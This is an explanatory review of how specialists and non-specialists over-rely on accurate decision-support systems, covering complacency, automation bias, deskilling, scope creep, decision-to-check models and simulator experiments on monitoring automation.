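# Over-reliance on accurate decision-support systems by specialists and non-specialists

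## What over-reliance means for specialists and for non-specialists

A decision-support system gives advice, an alert or a classification to a person who makes the final decision. Hospitals use such systems to flag suspicious X-rays and dangerous prescriptions, and airlines and factories use them to warn of faults. Good systems reduce mistakes, but they also make over-reliance possible. Over-reliance means following the system's advice, or assuming nothing is wrong because it gave no alert, when the system is wrong and someone should have checked. How this happens depends a great deal on whether the person could have done the task alone.

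Two invented examples show why. Both involve software that checks chest X-rays for collapsed lungs and is right about 95 times in 100. In the first, a hospital radiologist has used the software for two years. She initially read every X-ray herself and then compared her answer with the software's. It flagged some healthy lungs, but when it flagged nothing there was almost never anything to find, and she gradually began to look at its answer first. Late one evening, with thirty X-rays waiting, she glances at one with no flag, signs it off, and misses a thin rim of air beside the top of the left lung that she would have seen two years ago.

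An hour away, a nurse is alone on the night shift at a small clinic that runs the same software. The nurse has never learned to read a chest film and can't call a radiologist until morning. A young man comes in with chest pain. He has the same thin rim of air, but the software marks nothing, so the nurse sends him home.

The radiologist is a specialist, a user trained to do the task without the system. The nurse is also a professional but is a non-specialist for this task, as a patient using the software on a phone would be. The two differ in their catch rate, the share of the system's errors that a user notices and corrects. Over-reliance has lowered the radiologist's catch rate, but she could raise it immediately by examining the films carefully. The nurse's catch rate was never high, because the nurse could not read the films.

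### Where the terms come from

Concern about over-reliance began in aviation. In April 1976 NASA opened a confidential scheme through which pilots, air traffic controllers and others could report anything they thought had endangered a flight. Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*, counted 1,464 reports in the first three months and identified automation, especially warnings and alerts, as a source of human problems that people might not fully understand. In one case, radar processing at Miami's control centre failed for five minutes, but the screens still looked normal, and the message meant to alert controllers that the display had frozen also failed.

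Coding such incidents gave "complacency" a technical meaning. *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (Prinzel, 2002) repeats the definition of complacency as a self-satisfaction that can make people stop monitoring a system because they assume, without good reason, that it is working properly.

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" to mean over-reliance on automation and "disuse" to mean neglecting automation that would have helped. They used "abuse" to mean designers and managers automating a job without regard for the effect on human performance.

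The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier divided these errors into two kinds, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA on their joint programme. People make commission errors when they act on wrong advice, and omission errors when they fail to act because the system gave no warning. The radiologist and the nurse both made omission errors.

One of the experiments in that report shows both kinds of error, along with the benefit that makes people want such systems. Eighty undergraduates worked through simulated flights containing 100 events that required a response. Half of them had a monitoring aid, which stayed silent on six events and gave wrong instructions on six others. They knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges could not. On average, the students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six silent events, against 0.18 for those without it, and made 3.92 commission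 errors out of a possible six. They still did better overall, averaging 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. Because these were students on an unfamiliar task, little can be inferred about trained pilots from the size of the effect.

### The four outcomes of advice

Advice is right or wrong, and the user follows it or rejects it. The table lists the four combinations, counting silence as advice that nothing is wrong. The terms containing "adherence" and "overriding" are used in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026). *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, calls following wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting right advice under-reliance.

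| | The user follows the advice | The user rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Correct adherence: the software marks a collapsed lung and the user arranges treatment | Under-reliance (detrimental overriding): the software marks a collapsed lung and the user dismisses it as a false alarm |
| **The advice is wrong** | Over-reliance (detrimental adherence): the software misses a collapsed lung and the user sends the patient home | Corrective overriding: the software misses a collapsed lung and the user finds it anyway |

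The catch rate depends only on the bottom row. A user who accepts everything will be right 95 times in 100 with this software but have a catch rate of zero, so a good overall score can hide the problem. Mishra and colleagues found a similar problem when they asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with the help of an AI system. Some participants could see that the system's reading of the photographs agreed with its reading of the specifications. They followed the advice more often, but this did not mean they were better at judging when to follow it, because the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two readings agreed.

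Over-reliance is also a behavior, regardless of how people feel about the system. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, distinguish it from trust because people may rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. Skitka's students fit this distinction. They estimated the aid's reliability at about 81% when it was 94%, yet most of them followed its wrong instructions.

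The table leaves out what the user would have decided alone. Suppose the radiologist reads the film first, misses the air, and then sees that the software has marked nothing. Ten of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use a scheme that counts this as over-reliance. Another ten use a stricter scheme, which looks only at cases where the user's first answer differed from the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the stricter scheme because a person who agrees with the system may have reached the same answer independently.

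The strict scheme gives better evidence of influence, but it requires a first answer. The nurse could only guess, and the radiologist has stopped forming one, so the scheme is least suitable in the situations that cause most concern. The evidence is also skewed towards non-specialists, as 20 of the 22 studies recruited lay people or online workers.

Whether over-reliance or under-reliance is worse depends on what the user can fall back on. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), a study of community health workers, treats over-reliance as more serious, because a worker who rejects a correct answer still has her training, supervisors and peers, while one who acts on a wrong answer may give the wrong dose. This argument is persuasive where ordinary care is decent, but less so for a nurse alone at night, who might dismiss a correct warning and have nobody else to ask.

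Three quantities determine how often the system misses the condition and how often it flags people who do not have it. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag. The base rate is the share of all people examined who have the condition.

Suppose the software has a sensitivity and a specificity of 95% and examines 10,000 outpatients, of whom 100 have a collapsed lung. It flags 95 of those 100 and 495 of the 9,900 without one, so about one flag in six is right. Of its 9,410 all-clears, five are wrong. If it examines 10,000 emergency patients, of whom 2,000 have a collapsed lung, about five flags in six are right, but 100 of the 7,700 all-clears are wrong. Overall accuracy is 95% in both settings, but an all-clear is about 24 times as likely to be wrong in the emergency department.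 A radiologist who learned to trust all-clears with outpatients would trust them too much there. The outpatient figures also show how under-reliance starts. Parasuraman and Riley blame disuse largely on false alarms, which often arise because designers set the alarm threshold without considering the base rate.

### Complacency, automation bias and deskilling

Writers often treat over-reliance, weakened skill and complacency as the same thing. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis*, for example, uses the term automation complacency for both over-relying on automation and the weakening of human skill. The three are worth distinguishing because a person can have one without the others.

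Complacency means checking a system less often or less closely than its error rate and the stakes warrant. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, object to inferring complacency only after an error has slipped through. That is circular, because the error is used as evidence of the complacency that is supposed to explain it. They describe comparing how often people actually check with how often they ought to instead. On that view, a radiologist may be complacent for a year without harming anyone, and a colleague who checks sensibly may still miss something. The difficulty is that someone has to work out the right amount of checking, which may be quite low when the system is very reliable and the queue is long. Researchers have observed complacency in both experts and novices, more often when the system is highly reliable and other work competes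 for attention.

Automation bias means using the system's output as a substitute for seeking and weighing the evidence oneself. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes clinicians who accept the machine's guidance and stop looking for confirmation, an effect reportedly strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal. The nurse could have shown this bias even without being able to read an X-ray. The nurse could still listen to the patient's chest and measure their oxygen level, but an unmarked X-ray may have made both seem unnecessary.

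Automation bias leads to errors both when a system gives incorrect advice and when it fails to warn of a problem. In the experiment reported in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, correct computer support reduced prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect support increased them by 86.6%. When the system failed to raise an alert, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than they did with no system.

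Deskilling is the loss of the ability to do a task unaided after working with a system. The radiologist was complacent if she can see the air when she looks carefully at the film, but if she still cannot see it, she may have lost the skill, and telling her to be more careful will not help. The nurse cannot be deskilled at reading X-rays because the nurse never had that skill. In *AI as Teammate*, Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) distinguish deskilling from two training problems, never-skilling, in which a learner fails to acquire an ability, and mis-skilling, in which the learner acquires a faulty version that seems correct. A trainee who has always read films with the software switched on is at risk of both.

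### Scope creep and planned delegation

A system's intended use is the task, the users and the cases for which its maker tested it and a regulator approved it. Scope creep occurs when use of the system spreads beyond that, or beyond what the user is competent to judge.

Sometimes the software spreads to new users, as it did at the clinic. *Teaching AI for Radiology Applications*, a syllabus from four radiology and medical physics societies, lists nurses, clinics and insurers among the potential users of medical AI, and warns that many of them may not know its strengths and weaknesses. Sometimes the same users apply the software to a new task. A hospital might buy it to decide which films a radiologist reads first, and a year later use its all-clear results to decide which patients go home.

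The spread of reliance to new kinds of case is harder to notice, because nobody has to decide to extend it. Children may start to appear among the adult patients, or the hospital may replace its X-ray machine. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes how a normally reliable system can receive an input unlike its training data and predict a low risk of cancer with high confidence, leading a busy clinician to stop considering alternatives. Specialists are as exposed to this danger as anyone, though they are better placed to notice that the X-rays look different.

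Users may also struggle to find out the limits of a product's intended use. *How AI should be used in radiology* found that a significant number of commercial products had incomplete or ambiguous statements of intended use. Yet intended purpose determines whether European law treats software as a medical device, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains.

Going beyond the intended use is not always wrong. *Do Specialized Medical LLMs Demand a Radically New Approach* points out that clinicians have long used medicines and devices in ways their makers did not intend. In the pilot survey in *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, some respondents feared that a strict rule would stifle innovation, and one mentioned the prescribing of diabetes drugs for weight loss. Others wanted AI used only as designed because that use had probably been evaluated.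 The comparison with medicines works better for specialists, because a doctor who prescribes a drug for a new purpose can usually judge whether it is working, but the nurse has no such way to judge the software's reading.

Planned delegation can look the same as over-reliance from the outside. A non-specialist still uses a system to make a decision that once needed a specialist, but the maker designed the system for non-specialists and tested it with them. Public defibrillators, for example, analyse a heart rhythm and tell a passer-by whether to give a shock. For the X-ray software, planned delegation would mean testing it with nurses, on the patients who come to small clinics, and measuring how often nurse and software together got the decision wrong. It would also mean having a rule for difficult cases, such as referring any patient with unexplained chest pain whatever the software shows.

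This would not teach the nurse to read a film, but it would move much of the checking to before the clinic switched the software on. That checking would cover only the patients and decisions in the trial, so the use of a delegated system can also creep beyond what was tested. Regulators do not yet have a category for every such user. According to *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, the US Food and Drug Administration had indicated that it would treat decision support for patients and caregivers as a medical device, but it had no category for AI meant to guide an untrained bystander in an emergency.

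## Theory: why better advice can weaken checking

A more accurate system makes fewer mistakes, but the people who use it may also catch fewer of them. How many get through depends on both:

Uncaught errors = (1 − accuracy) × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose a hospital's system is right in 80 of 100 cases and its users catch 70% of its errors. Six of the 20 errors get through. The hospital then buys a system that is right in 90 cases, but users check it less carefully and catch only 20% of its errors. Eight of the ten errors get through, so patients are worse off. If the next version is right in 95 cases and the catch rate stays at 20%, four errors get through, fewer than with the first system.

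The second system does harm because its users miss 80% of the errors, up from 30%. Halving a system's errors leaves more of them uncaught only if the share that users miss more than doubles. This share cannot more than double for users who already missed at least half of the errors, so the users with the most to lose are those who were good at checking.

The formula leaves out the correct advice that users reject, and people who check carefully tend to reject some. If users of the 80% system reject 5% of its correct advice, they add four errors to the six that got through, making ten. If users of the 90% system reject only 1%, they add about one error to the eight, making about nine, slightly fewer than with the 80% system. A study that measures only how often people follow wrong advice can miss the errors that come from rejecting correct advice.

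### A model of the decision to check

The arithmetic does not explain why the catch rate should fall. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* offers an explanation based on the effort that checking takes, sets it out as a mathematical model and tests it on professional recruiters. In the model, a recruiter decides whether to hire a candidate, who is either good or poor. A system gives each candidate a score s between 0 and 1. Among good candidates, the scores have the density a·s^(a−1), a curve that shows how common each score is. Among poor candidates, the density is the mirror image, a·(1 − s)^(a−1). The number a measures the system's precision. When a is 1, good and poor candidates are equally likely to get any given score, so the score is useless. As a rises, good candidates' scores move towards 1 and poor candidates' scores towards 0.

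The recruiter uses the score to work out the probability that the candidate is good, which statisticians call the posterior. If half of all candidates are good, Bayes' rule gives:

P(good | s) = s^(a−1) ÷ [s^(a−1) + (1 − s)^(a−1)]

The recruiter can now follow the score or study the application, which takes effort C and always reveals whether the candidate is good. A correct decision is worth 1, so studying is worth 1 − C and following the score is worth the probability that it is right. Studying is the better choice only when the posterior lies between C and 1 − C. If C is 0.2, the recruiter studies candidates whose chance of being good is between 20% and 80%, and follows the score for everyone else.

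All the mistakes occur among the candidates whom the recruiter does not study. Call t the score at which the posterior equals C. Rearranging the formula gives:

(t ÷ (1 − t))^(a−1) = C ÷ (1 − C)

The recruiter rejects everyone who scores below t. The share of good candidates who score that low is the area under their curve from 0 to t, which is t^a. The same share of poor candidates score above 1 − t, and the recruiter wrongly hires them. The recruiter and system together are therefore right with probability 1 − t^a.

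When C is 0.2, the right-hand side of the equation is 0.25. If a is 2.5, then t ÷ (1 − t) is about 0.397, so t is about 0.284 and t^a is about 0.043. Joint accuracy is therefore 95.7%. A system that worked alone and recommended everyone who scored above 0.5 would be right with probability 1 − 0.5^a, or 82%. The table repeats the calculation for a weaker and a stronger system.

| Precision (a) | System alone | Applications studied | Catch rate | Joint accuracy |
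|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 65% | 90% | 96% | 98.6% |
| 2.5 | 82% | 39% | 76% | 95.7% |
| 4 | 94% | 12% | 64% | 97.8% |

Replacing the 65% system with the 82% system halves the errors, but the share the recruiter misses rises from 4% to 24%, so more errors get through. Replacing the 82% system with the 94% system cuts the errors by almost two-thirds while the share missed rises only from 24% to 36%, so joint accuracy recovers. Joint accuracy is lowest, at about 95.6%, when the system alone is right about 80% of the time, but this is still far better than the system would do on its own.

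### When checking is imperfect

Dell'Acqua proves that joint accuracy dips by comparing two extremes. The recruiter is always right with a useless system, because he or she studies every application, and also with a perfect one, because its advice is never wrong. Some mistakes slip through with any system in between, so joint accuracy must fall before it rises as the system improves. The proof's weak point is its assumption that effort always reveals the truth, since no radiologist reads every film correctly. Dell'Acqua acknowledges this and expects the curve to look like a J instead of a U when effort is fallible.

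Suppose that studying an application gives the right answer 90% of the time and still costs 0.2. Studying is now worth only 0.7, so the recruiter does it only when the posterior lies between 0.3 and 0.7. With no useful advice, the recruiter is right 90% of the time. As the system improves, joint accuracy still falls at first, but only to about 86%, when the system alone would be right 69% of the time. It returns to 90% once the system alone is right about 83% of the time, and reaches 96% with the strongest system in the table.

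Joint accuracy does not dip for a less skilled user. If studying gives the right answer less than 70% of the time, its value after subtracting the effort is below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Such a user never studies, so joint accuracy equals the system's accuracy and rises with it.

The even odds matter too. If only one candidate in 100 were good, a recruiter who found reading just as much effort and had no system would reject everyone unread and be right 99% of the time. A system could then only increase checking, by raising a few candidates' chances of being good above the 20% line. Disease screening has similar odds, but a missed cancer does far more damage than a false alarm, and the model counts all mistakes equally. Weighting missed cases heavily enough would give the radiologist a reason to read every film, and would make a dip possible again.

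Dell'Acqua also proves that recruiters who underrate the system make better joint decisions, because distrust leads them to study more. This result holds only because the model assumes that study always reveals the right answer. If recruiters who studied were right only 90% of the time, overruling a system with a well-calibrated confidence of 97% would usually make the decision worse.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) offers a more general test of when sharper advice backfires. It measures how often people decide correctly when told that the answer is "yes" with probability x. For example, a vague system might report 70% for every case, while a sharper one reports 50% for half of those cases and 90% for the rest. In Dell'Acqua's model with C at 0.2, a recruiter told 50% or 70% studies the application and is always right, but a recruiter told 90% does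 not study it and is right nine times in ten. The sharper system therefore lowers joint accuracy from 100% to 95%. Whether this happens to real people depends on how much their effort drops when the advice sounds confident.

The three economists measured this with 1,501 online participants, who judged whether statements were true or false with an AI system's estimate on the screen. People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the system was certain than when it rated true and false equally likely. Sharper advice still improved accuracy. The researchers predicted that people who saw the full estimate would get 73.5% of answers right, compared with 67.3% for people told only how many of the statements were true. Results from a second experiment were within 1.6 points of each prediction. Effort fell, as Dell'Acqua's model implies, but accuracy did not dip as it had among the recruiters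 he studied. One likely reason is that the online participants were poor at checking the statements themselves, so they had little accuracy to lose by making less effort.

### Attention and rare errors

Economic models treat checking as a choice, but people may also check less without deciding to. The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued in 2010 that complacency depends on where people's attention goes. Someone with several things to do attends to whatever seems to need it, and a system that has worked well for months does not seem to need it. This explanation fits a radiologist with thirty films waiting better than one with an empty list. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a computer simulation based on connectionist principles, the ideas behind neural networks. The simulation reproduces both the basic complacency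 effect and the effect of periodically handing control back to the operator.

People's attention can also wander when they have no other task. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 members of the public search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering. It is less clear that a better system makes attention wander more. Researchers at the French aerospace laboratory ONERA expected this effect, but concluded in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* that mind wandering did not depend on how reliable the automation was. They tested only 16 people, so they could have missed a moderate effect.

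People may miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, even if they are paying attention. When Jeremy Wolfe, a psychologist who studies visual search, and his colleagues had people look for targets in cluttered images, cutting the share of images with a target from 50% to 1% raised the share of targets missed from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Targets can be even rarer in real screening. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts breast cancer at three or four cases per 1,000 women screened in North America. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect, as *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual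 search performance* lists only one that worked. It mixed in bursts of trials with many targets and feedback, but it also raised false alarms.

That side effect suggests that when targets are rare, people become less willing to call something a target, as well as less likely to see one. Radiologists seem to do the same. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, had three radiologists reread 758 old mammograms, half of them from women who were diagnosed with cancer within the following two years. The original readers, working in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, had found 61% of these cancers and correctly cleared 98% of the healthy women. The new readers, working through a list that was half cancers, found 81% and cleared only 67%. The two groups were different people, and the new readers had no earlier images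 or patient histories, so rarity may not account for the whole gap. Still, the new readers found more cancers with less information, which is hard to explain by skill alone.

When someone checks a decision-support system's advice, the rare target is the system's error, and each improvement makes it rarer. None of these experiments tested this directly, because people were searching for objects or tumours rather than mistakes in advice. In Wolfe's experiment, the miss rate rose about fourfold when targets became fifty times rarer. At those rates, people viewing 1,000 images would miss 35 of 500 targets when they were common and three of ten when they were rare. If the effect carries over to checking advice, a system whose errors became rarer on that scale would still leave far fewer uncaught, even if its users stopped spotting them altogether.

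Extremely rare targets are more worrying. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-search game found 92% of the forbidden items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The miss rate was about nine times as high for items that were at least six or seven times as rare. At that ratio, the higher miss rate could cancel most or all of the gain from a better system.

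### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described a deeper problem, which would remain even if people never got bored or busy. The paper is mainly about chemical plants and similar industries, with some examples from aircraft. Engineers automate a job because the machine does it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that the machine is doing it properly. Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task". If a computer weighs more information than a person can, and does it faster, the person cannot follow its reasoning as it works and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough for the task, it is a poor standard for judging the result.

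A weaker judge may still notice some of a stronger one's mistakes, but has trouble telling them apart from their own. Suppose a system is right in 95 of 100 yes-or-no cases and a doctor is right in 80, and they err independently. The doctor will disagree with four of the system's five errors, but also with 19 of its 95 correct answers. If the doctor always sticks to their own judgment, they will be right 80 times, compared with 95 if they always follow the system. To do better than the system, the doctor needs another way to settle the 23 disagreements, such as another scan or a colleague's opinion.

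Bainbridge also explained how people get worse at checking over time. People recall knowledge easily only if they use it often, and an operator who watches a machine all day rarely uses that knowledge. She reported a concern that the automated plants of 1983 were relying on former manual operators, whose skills the next generation would not have. The same could be true of a hospital whose senior radiologists learned to read films before the software arrived. Operators also tend to have to step in when something unusual is happening, which is when they need more skill than average. Bainbridge's final irony was that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

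She therefore recommended designing automatic systems to fail obviously, because a system that compensates for a developing fault can hide the fault until it is too late to control. If a person has to check the details of a computer's decisions, she argued, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even if that is less efficient. She thought it would be a mistake to make the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

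### When checking less is the right choice

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki thought the idea of complacency was unfair to operators. Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes their objection from 2000 that calling operators complacent blames them for missing a signal when the fault may lie in the system's design. Merritt and colleagues also warn against inferring complacency from a missed error, because checking takes time and the best amount of it may be low.

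Suppose a check takes two minutes and finds 90% of errors, and each uncaught error takes an hour to fix. If the system is wrong in 20% of cases, a check saves nearly 11 minutes of correction time on average, so it is worth doing. If the system is wrong in 2% of cases, a check saves only about one minute, which is less than it takes. A sensible user then stops checking, and the catch rate falls to zero. If an uncaught error takes ten hours to fix, checking is worthwhile even at the 2% error rate.

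Dell'Acqua's recruiter is also sensible in this way. Joint accuracy minus the recruiter's effort is about 0.81 with the 65% system, 0.88 with the 82% system and 0.95 with the 94% system. Every improvement leaves the recruiter better off, including the one that makes the decisions worse. That one harms the employer and the candidates, who bear the mistakes but none of the effort. In a hospital, the burden of a check depends largely on the length of the radiologist's queue, which managers control.

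The best amount of checking is harder to work out in practice. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the best rate of checking for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. That rate was the same however reliable the automation was, which conflicts with the two-minute example. Applied to earlier data, the model showed that people with consistently reliable automation divided their attention inefficiently at first but improved over time, whereas complacency should have made them worse as their trust grew. Whether a user counts as complacent can therefore depend on the penalties the researcher builds into the model.

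The objection is a sound warning about blame but a weaker defence of not checking, because a user has to know the system's error rate to choose well. Someone who has seen 200 correct all-clears in a row cannot rule out an error rate of about 1.5%, since a system with that rate would still produce such a run about one time in 20. That rate is too high to ignore where a mistake can kill. A user who stops checking altogether also cannot tell if the system gets worse.

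### Users with nothing to check against

The nurse in the night clinic caught almost none of the software's errors on X-rays. For such a user, a more accurate system means fewer errors get through, as long as it stays as accurate in the clinic as it was in testing. Suppose it was right in 90% of test cases but is right in only 80% of clinic cases. A specialist who catches 70% of errors would let through six errors per 100 cases instead of three. The nurse would let through about 20 instead of ten, and might have no sign that accuracy had fallen.

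Bainbridge asked whether an unskilled person could monitor an automated system and call a supervisor when something went wrong. The monitor would have to know what correct behaviour looked like, which might take special training or a special display. The supervisor would also need to have kept the skills to take over. If a clinic relies on phoning a radiologist, that radiologist must still be able to read a film without the software.

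People without specialist training may still have evidence of their own. The fact-checkers whom Agarwal and colleagues recruited were ordinary members of the public, but they could search the web, and they used outside sources for 64% of the statements. When the AI system gave even odds, they were right 62% of the time, clearly better than chance. When it was confident, they would have done better to follow it, and they failed to do so mainly because they were too sure of their own findings. These gains and losses almost cancelled out, so people with the system's help were right 73.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the system alone. The researchers estimate that if a 2026 model, GPT-5.6 Sol, replaced the older GPT-4o, even the best division of labour between people and system would add almost nothing to the system's own accuracy.

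The fact-checkers' contributions came from information that the system lacked. If a person's only evidence is the system's output, such as an explanation of its answer, they will tend to be wrong whenever the system is. The nurse can therefore check the system better with a stethoscope and oxygen monitor than by looking at the screen again.

A non-specialist may also not know that a flag is less likely to be correct where the disease is rarer, as it was for the X-ray software among outpatients. For example, a positive result from a test with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity is right about 70% of the time in a hospital clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, but only about 9% of the time in a pharmacy where 1% of customers have it. The pharmacy's false positives do little harm if a positive result leads to a cheap second test, but if it leads straight to treatment, about ten healthy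 people are treated for every one who is ill.

This calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in the new setting, and they may not. A threshold chosen for one group of patients can also be wrong for another. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues tested software with a threshold chosen for ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, on a group of women of whom half had cancer. Without the software, the radiologists missed 72 of the 379 cancers and recalled 124 healthy women. With it, they missed 95 and recalled 53. A user who could not read mammograms and simply followed the software would have made the fewest mistakes in total but missed the most cancers, with 118 missed and 15 healthy women recalled.

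## Experiments that vary the accuracy of the system

A more accurate system can lead to more uncaught errors if its users check it much less carefully. Researchers test this by giving similar groups of people systems of different accuracy and recording how many errors each group catches. Most of these experiments found that people monitor a system less well when it seems dependable. The evidence is weaker that accuracy alone causes this, or that the reduced checking does enough harm to cancel the benefit of better advice.

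### Watching gauges in a flight simulation

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, had 24 adults do three jobs at once on a simple flight simulator. The participants used a joystick to keep a target in the middle of a window, switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at the right level, and supervised a computer that monitored four gauges. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, a gauge drifted out of range. The computer usually detected the fault, lit a red warning and fixed it. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the drifting pointer and press a key.

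The computer caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block for some participants and nine for others. For the rest, it alternated between the two levels. Everyone worked for two hours, spread over four sessions. They knew the computer could miss faults, but the researchers had told them to concentrate on steering and fuel.

After the first 40 minutes, participants whose computer alternated in accuracy were catching more than 80% of the faults it missed. Those whose computer had constant accuracy caught significantly fewer from the second block onwards. They improved when the researchers switched the computer off for the last 20 minutes, but still did not match the other group.

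As the researchers had predicted, constancy weakened people's monitoring. They reasoned that people who use a system that always behaves the same way form a fixed idea of it early on and stop questioning it. They were more surprised to find no significant difference in monitoring between the two unchanging computers, although one missed seven faults in each block and the other only two. With 24 people divided among four schedules, though, the researchers could easily have failed to detect a moderate effect of accuracy.

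Later accounts tend to blur the distinction between high accuracy and constant accuracy. Merritt and colleagues summarise the group's work as showing that complacency is greatest when accuracy is both high and constant. Other experiments support an effect of accuracy itself. Merritt and colleagues describe one in which people detected more of a system's failures when it was less accurate, though still fewer than when they did the whole task by hand. In practice, high accuracy and constant accuracy usually go together.

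The effect depended on participants having other jobs to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments with 40 people in all. When participants also had to steer and manage fuel, those whose system had constant reliability fell behind at catching its misses after about 20 minutes. When participants only had to watch the gauges, they caught the misses very efficiently, however reliable the system was. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's later explanation that complacency depends on where people's attention goes.

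Eye-tracking studies support the same conclusion. According to Merritt and colleagues, people who missed a system's errors had looked less at the part of the screen that showed the automated task. Yet people still missed errors when researchers moved that task to the centre of the screen, so they can evidently have the task in front of them without attending to it.

A computer that misses at least two faults every ten minutes is far less reliable than anything an airline would install. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, tested systems with more realistic reliability. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures. Bailey and Scerbo also tested whether people would notice a single failure over three sessions. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring. People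 monitored worse as reliability rose, as they gained experience with the system and, above all, when the displays took more mental effort to check.

Trust in the system also rose with its reliability. In a doctoral dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, Bailey (2004) reports that monitoring was worse among people who trusted automation more and used it more often. This correlation does not establish that trust caused the poor monitoring.

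If failures are as rare in an experiment as in real use, a participant may meet only one, which is too few to estimate that person's catch rate. With one failure per person, a researcher would need more than 90 people in each group to have a good chance of telling a catch rate of 50% from one of 70%. Showing each person ten failures would take about 10,000 cases if the system is wrong once in 1,000. Most experimenters have therefore made failures far more common than they would be in a good product. If rarity itself makes failures harder to notice, as research on visual search suggests, these experiments may overstate how many failures people would catch at work.

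### Checking a diagnosis in a simulated plant

In the flight simulations, the computer fixed faults without human approval. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, studied a system closer to medical advice, which diagnoses a fault and leaves a person to decide whether to accept the diagnosis. They trained 56 engineering students to run a simulated life-support plant for a space capsule. When an alarm came on, the student had to work out which of nine faults had occurred and order the right repair. The students also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and respond to an icon that appeared at random.

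Each reading stayed hidden until the student clicked on it, so the software logged every reading that each student checked. The researchers had also worked out which readings a student needed to confirm each diagnosis. This let them measure complacency by comparing what students checked with what they should have checked, without inferring it from a mistake.

Fourteen students diagnosed every fault themselves, and 42 had a decision-support system. Every version of the system gave a diagnosis, but one also listed the repair steps, and another carried them out once the student agreed. The researchers warned the students that the system was not perfect and told them to check its diagnoses. It was then right about 18 faults in a row, over two hours, and wrong about the nineteenth.

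Of the 42 students with the system, 18 accepted its wrong diagnosis and 24 (57%) caught the error. The three versions did not differ significantly. Of the 14 students without the system, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. On the earlier faults, students with the system had diagnosed almost every one correctly, compared with about 91% for those without it. Over all 19 faults, about 98% of diagnoses were correct with the system and 91% without. The system clearly improved accuracy overall, even though its users did much worse on the one fault it got wrong. Whether it is worth using depends on how much damage that one mistake can do.

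The logs showed little sign that the students had stopped checking. On average they opened about 93% of the readings they needed, and that share did not fall over the two hours. They dropped only readings that were useful but not essential, which sensibly saved effort. Checks were slightly less complete for the most complex faults, particularly among students whose system carried out the repairs for them.

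Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to detect the error. They spent no longer on each reading than they did when the diagnosis was right, whereas students who caught the error spent longer. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". A record of which images or test results a doctor opened therefore cannot prove that the doctor checked the system's advice.

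A second experiment confirmed this with 88 new students, who all used the version that carried out repairs. When the system gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked the students what they had seen. Eleven had accepted the diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. Four had opened them but could not correctly recall what they showed, and three of these reported a normal nitrogen flow when it had been much too low. Only one of the eleven knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis, and he could not clearly explain why he had accepted it.

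This experiment also tested how a system's track record affects its users. Half the students saw the system make a mistake at the start, and half did not. The system then gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses before the final wrong one.

| Students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| **Had not seen the system fail** | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
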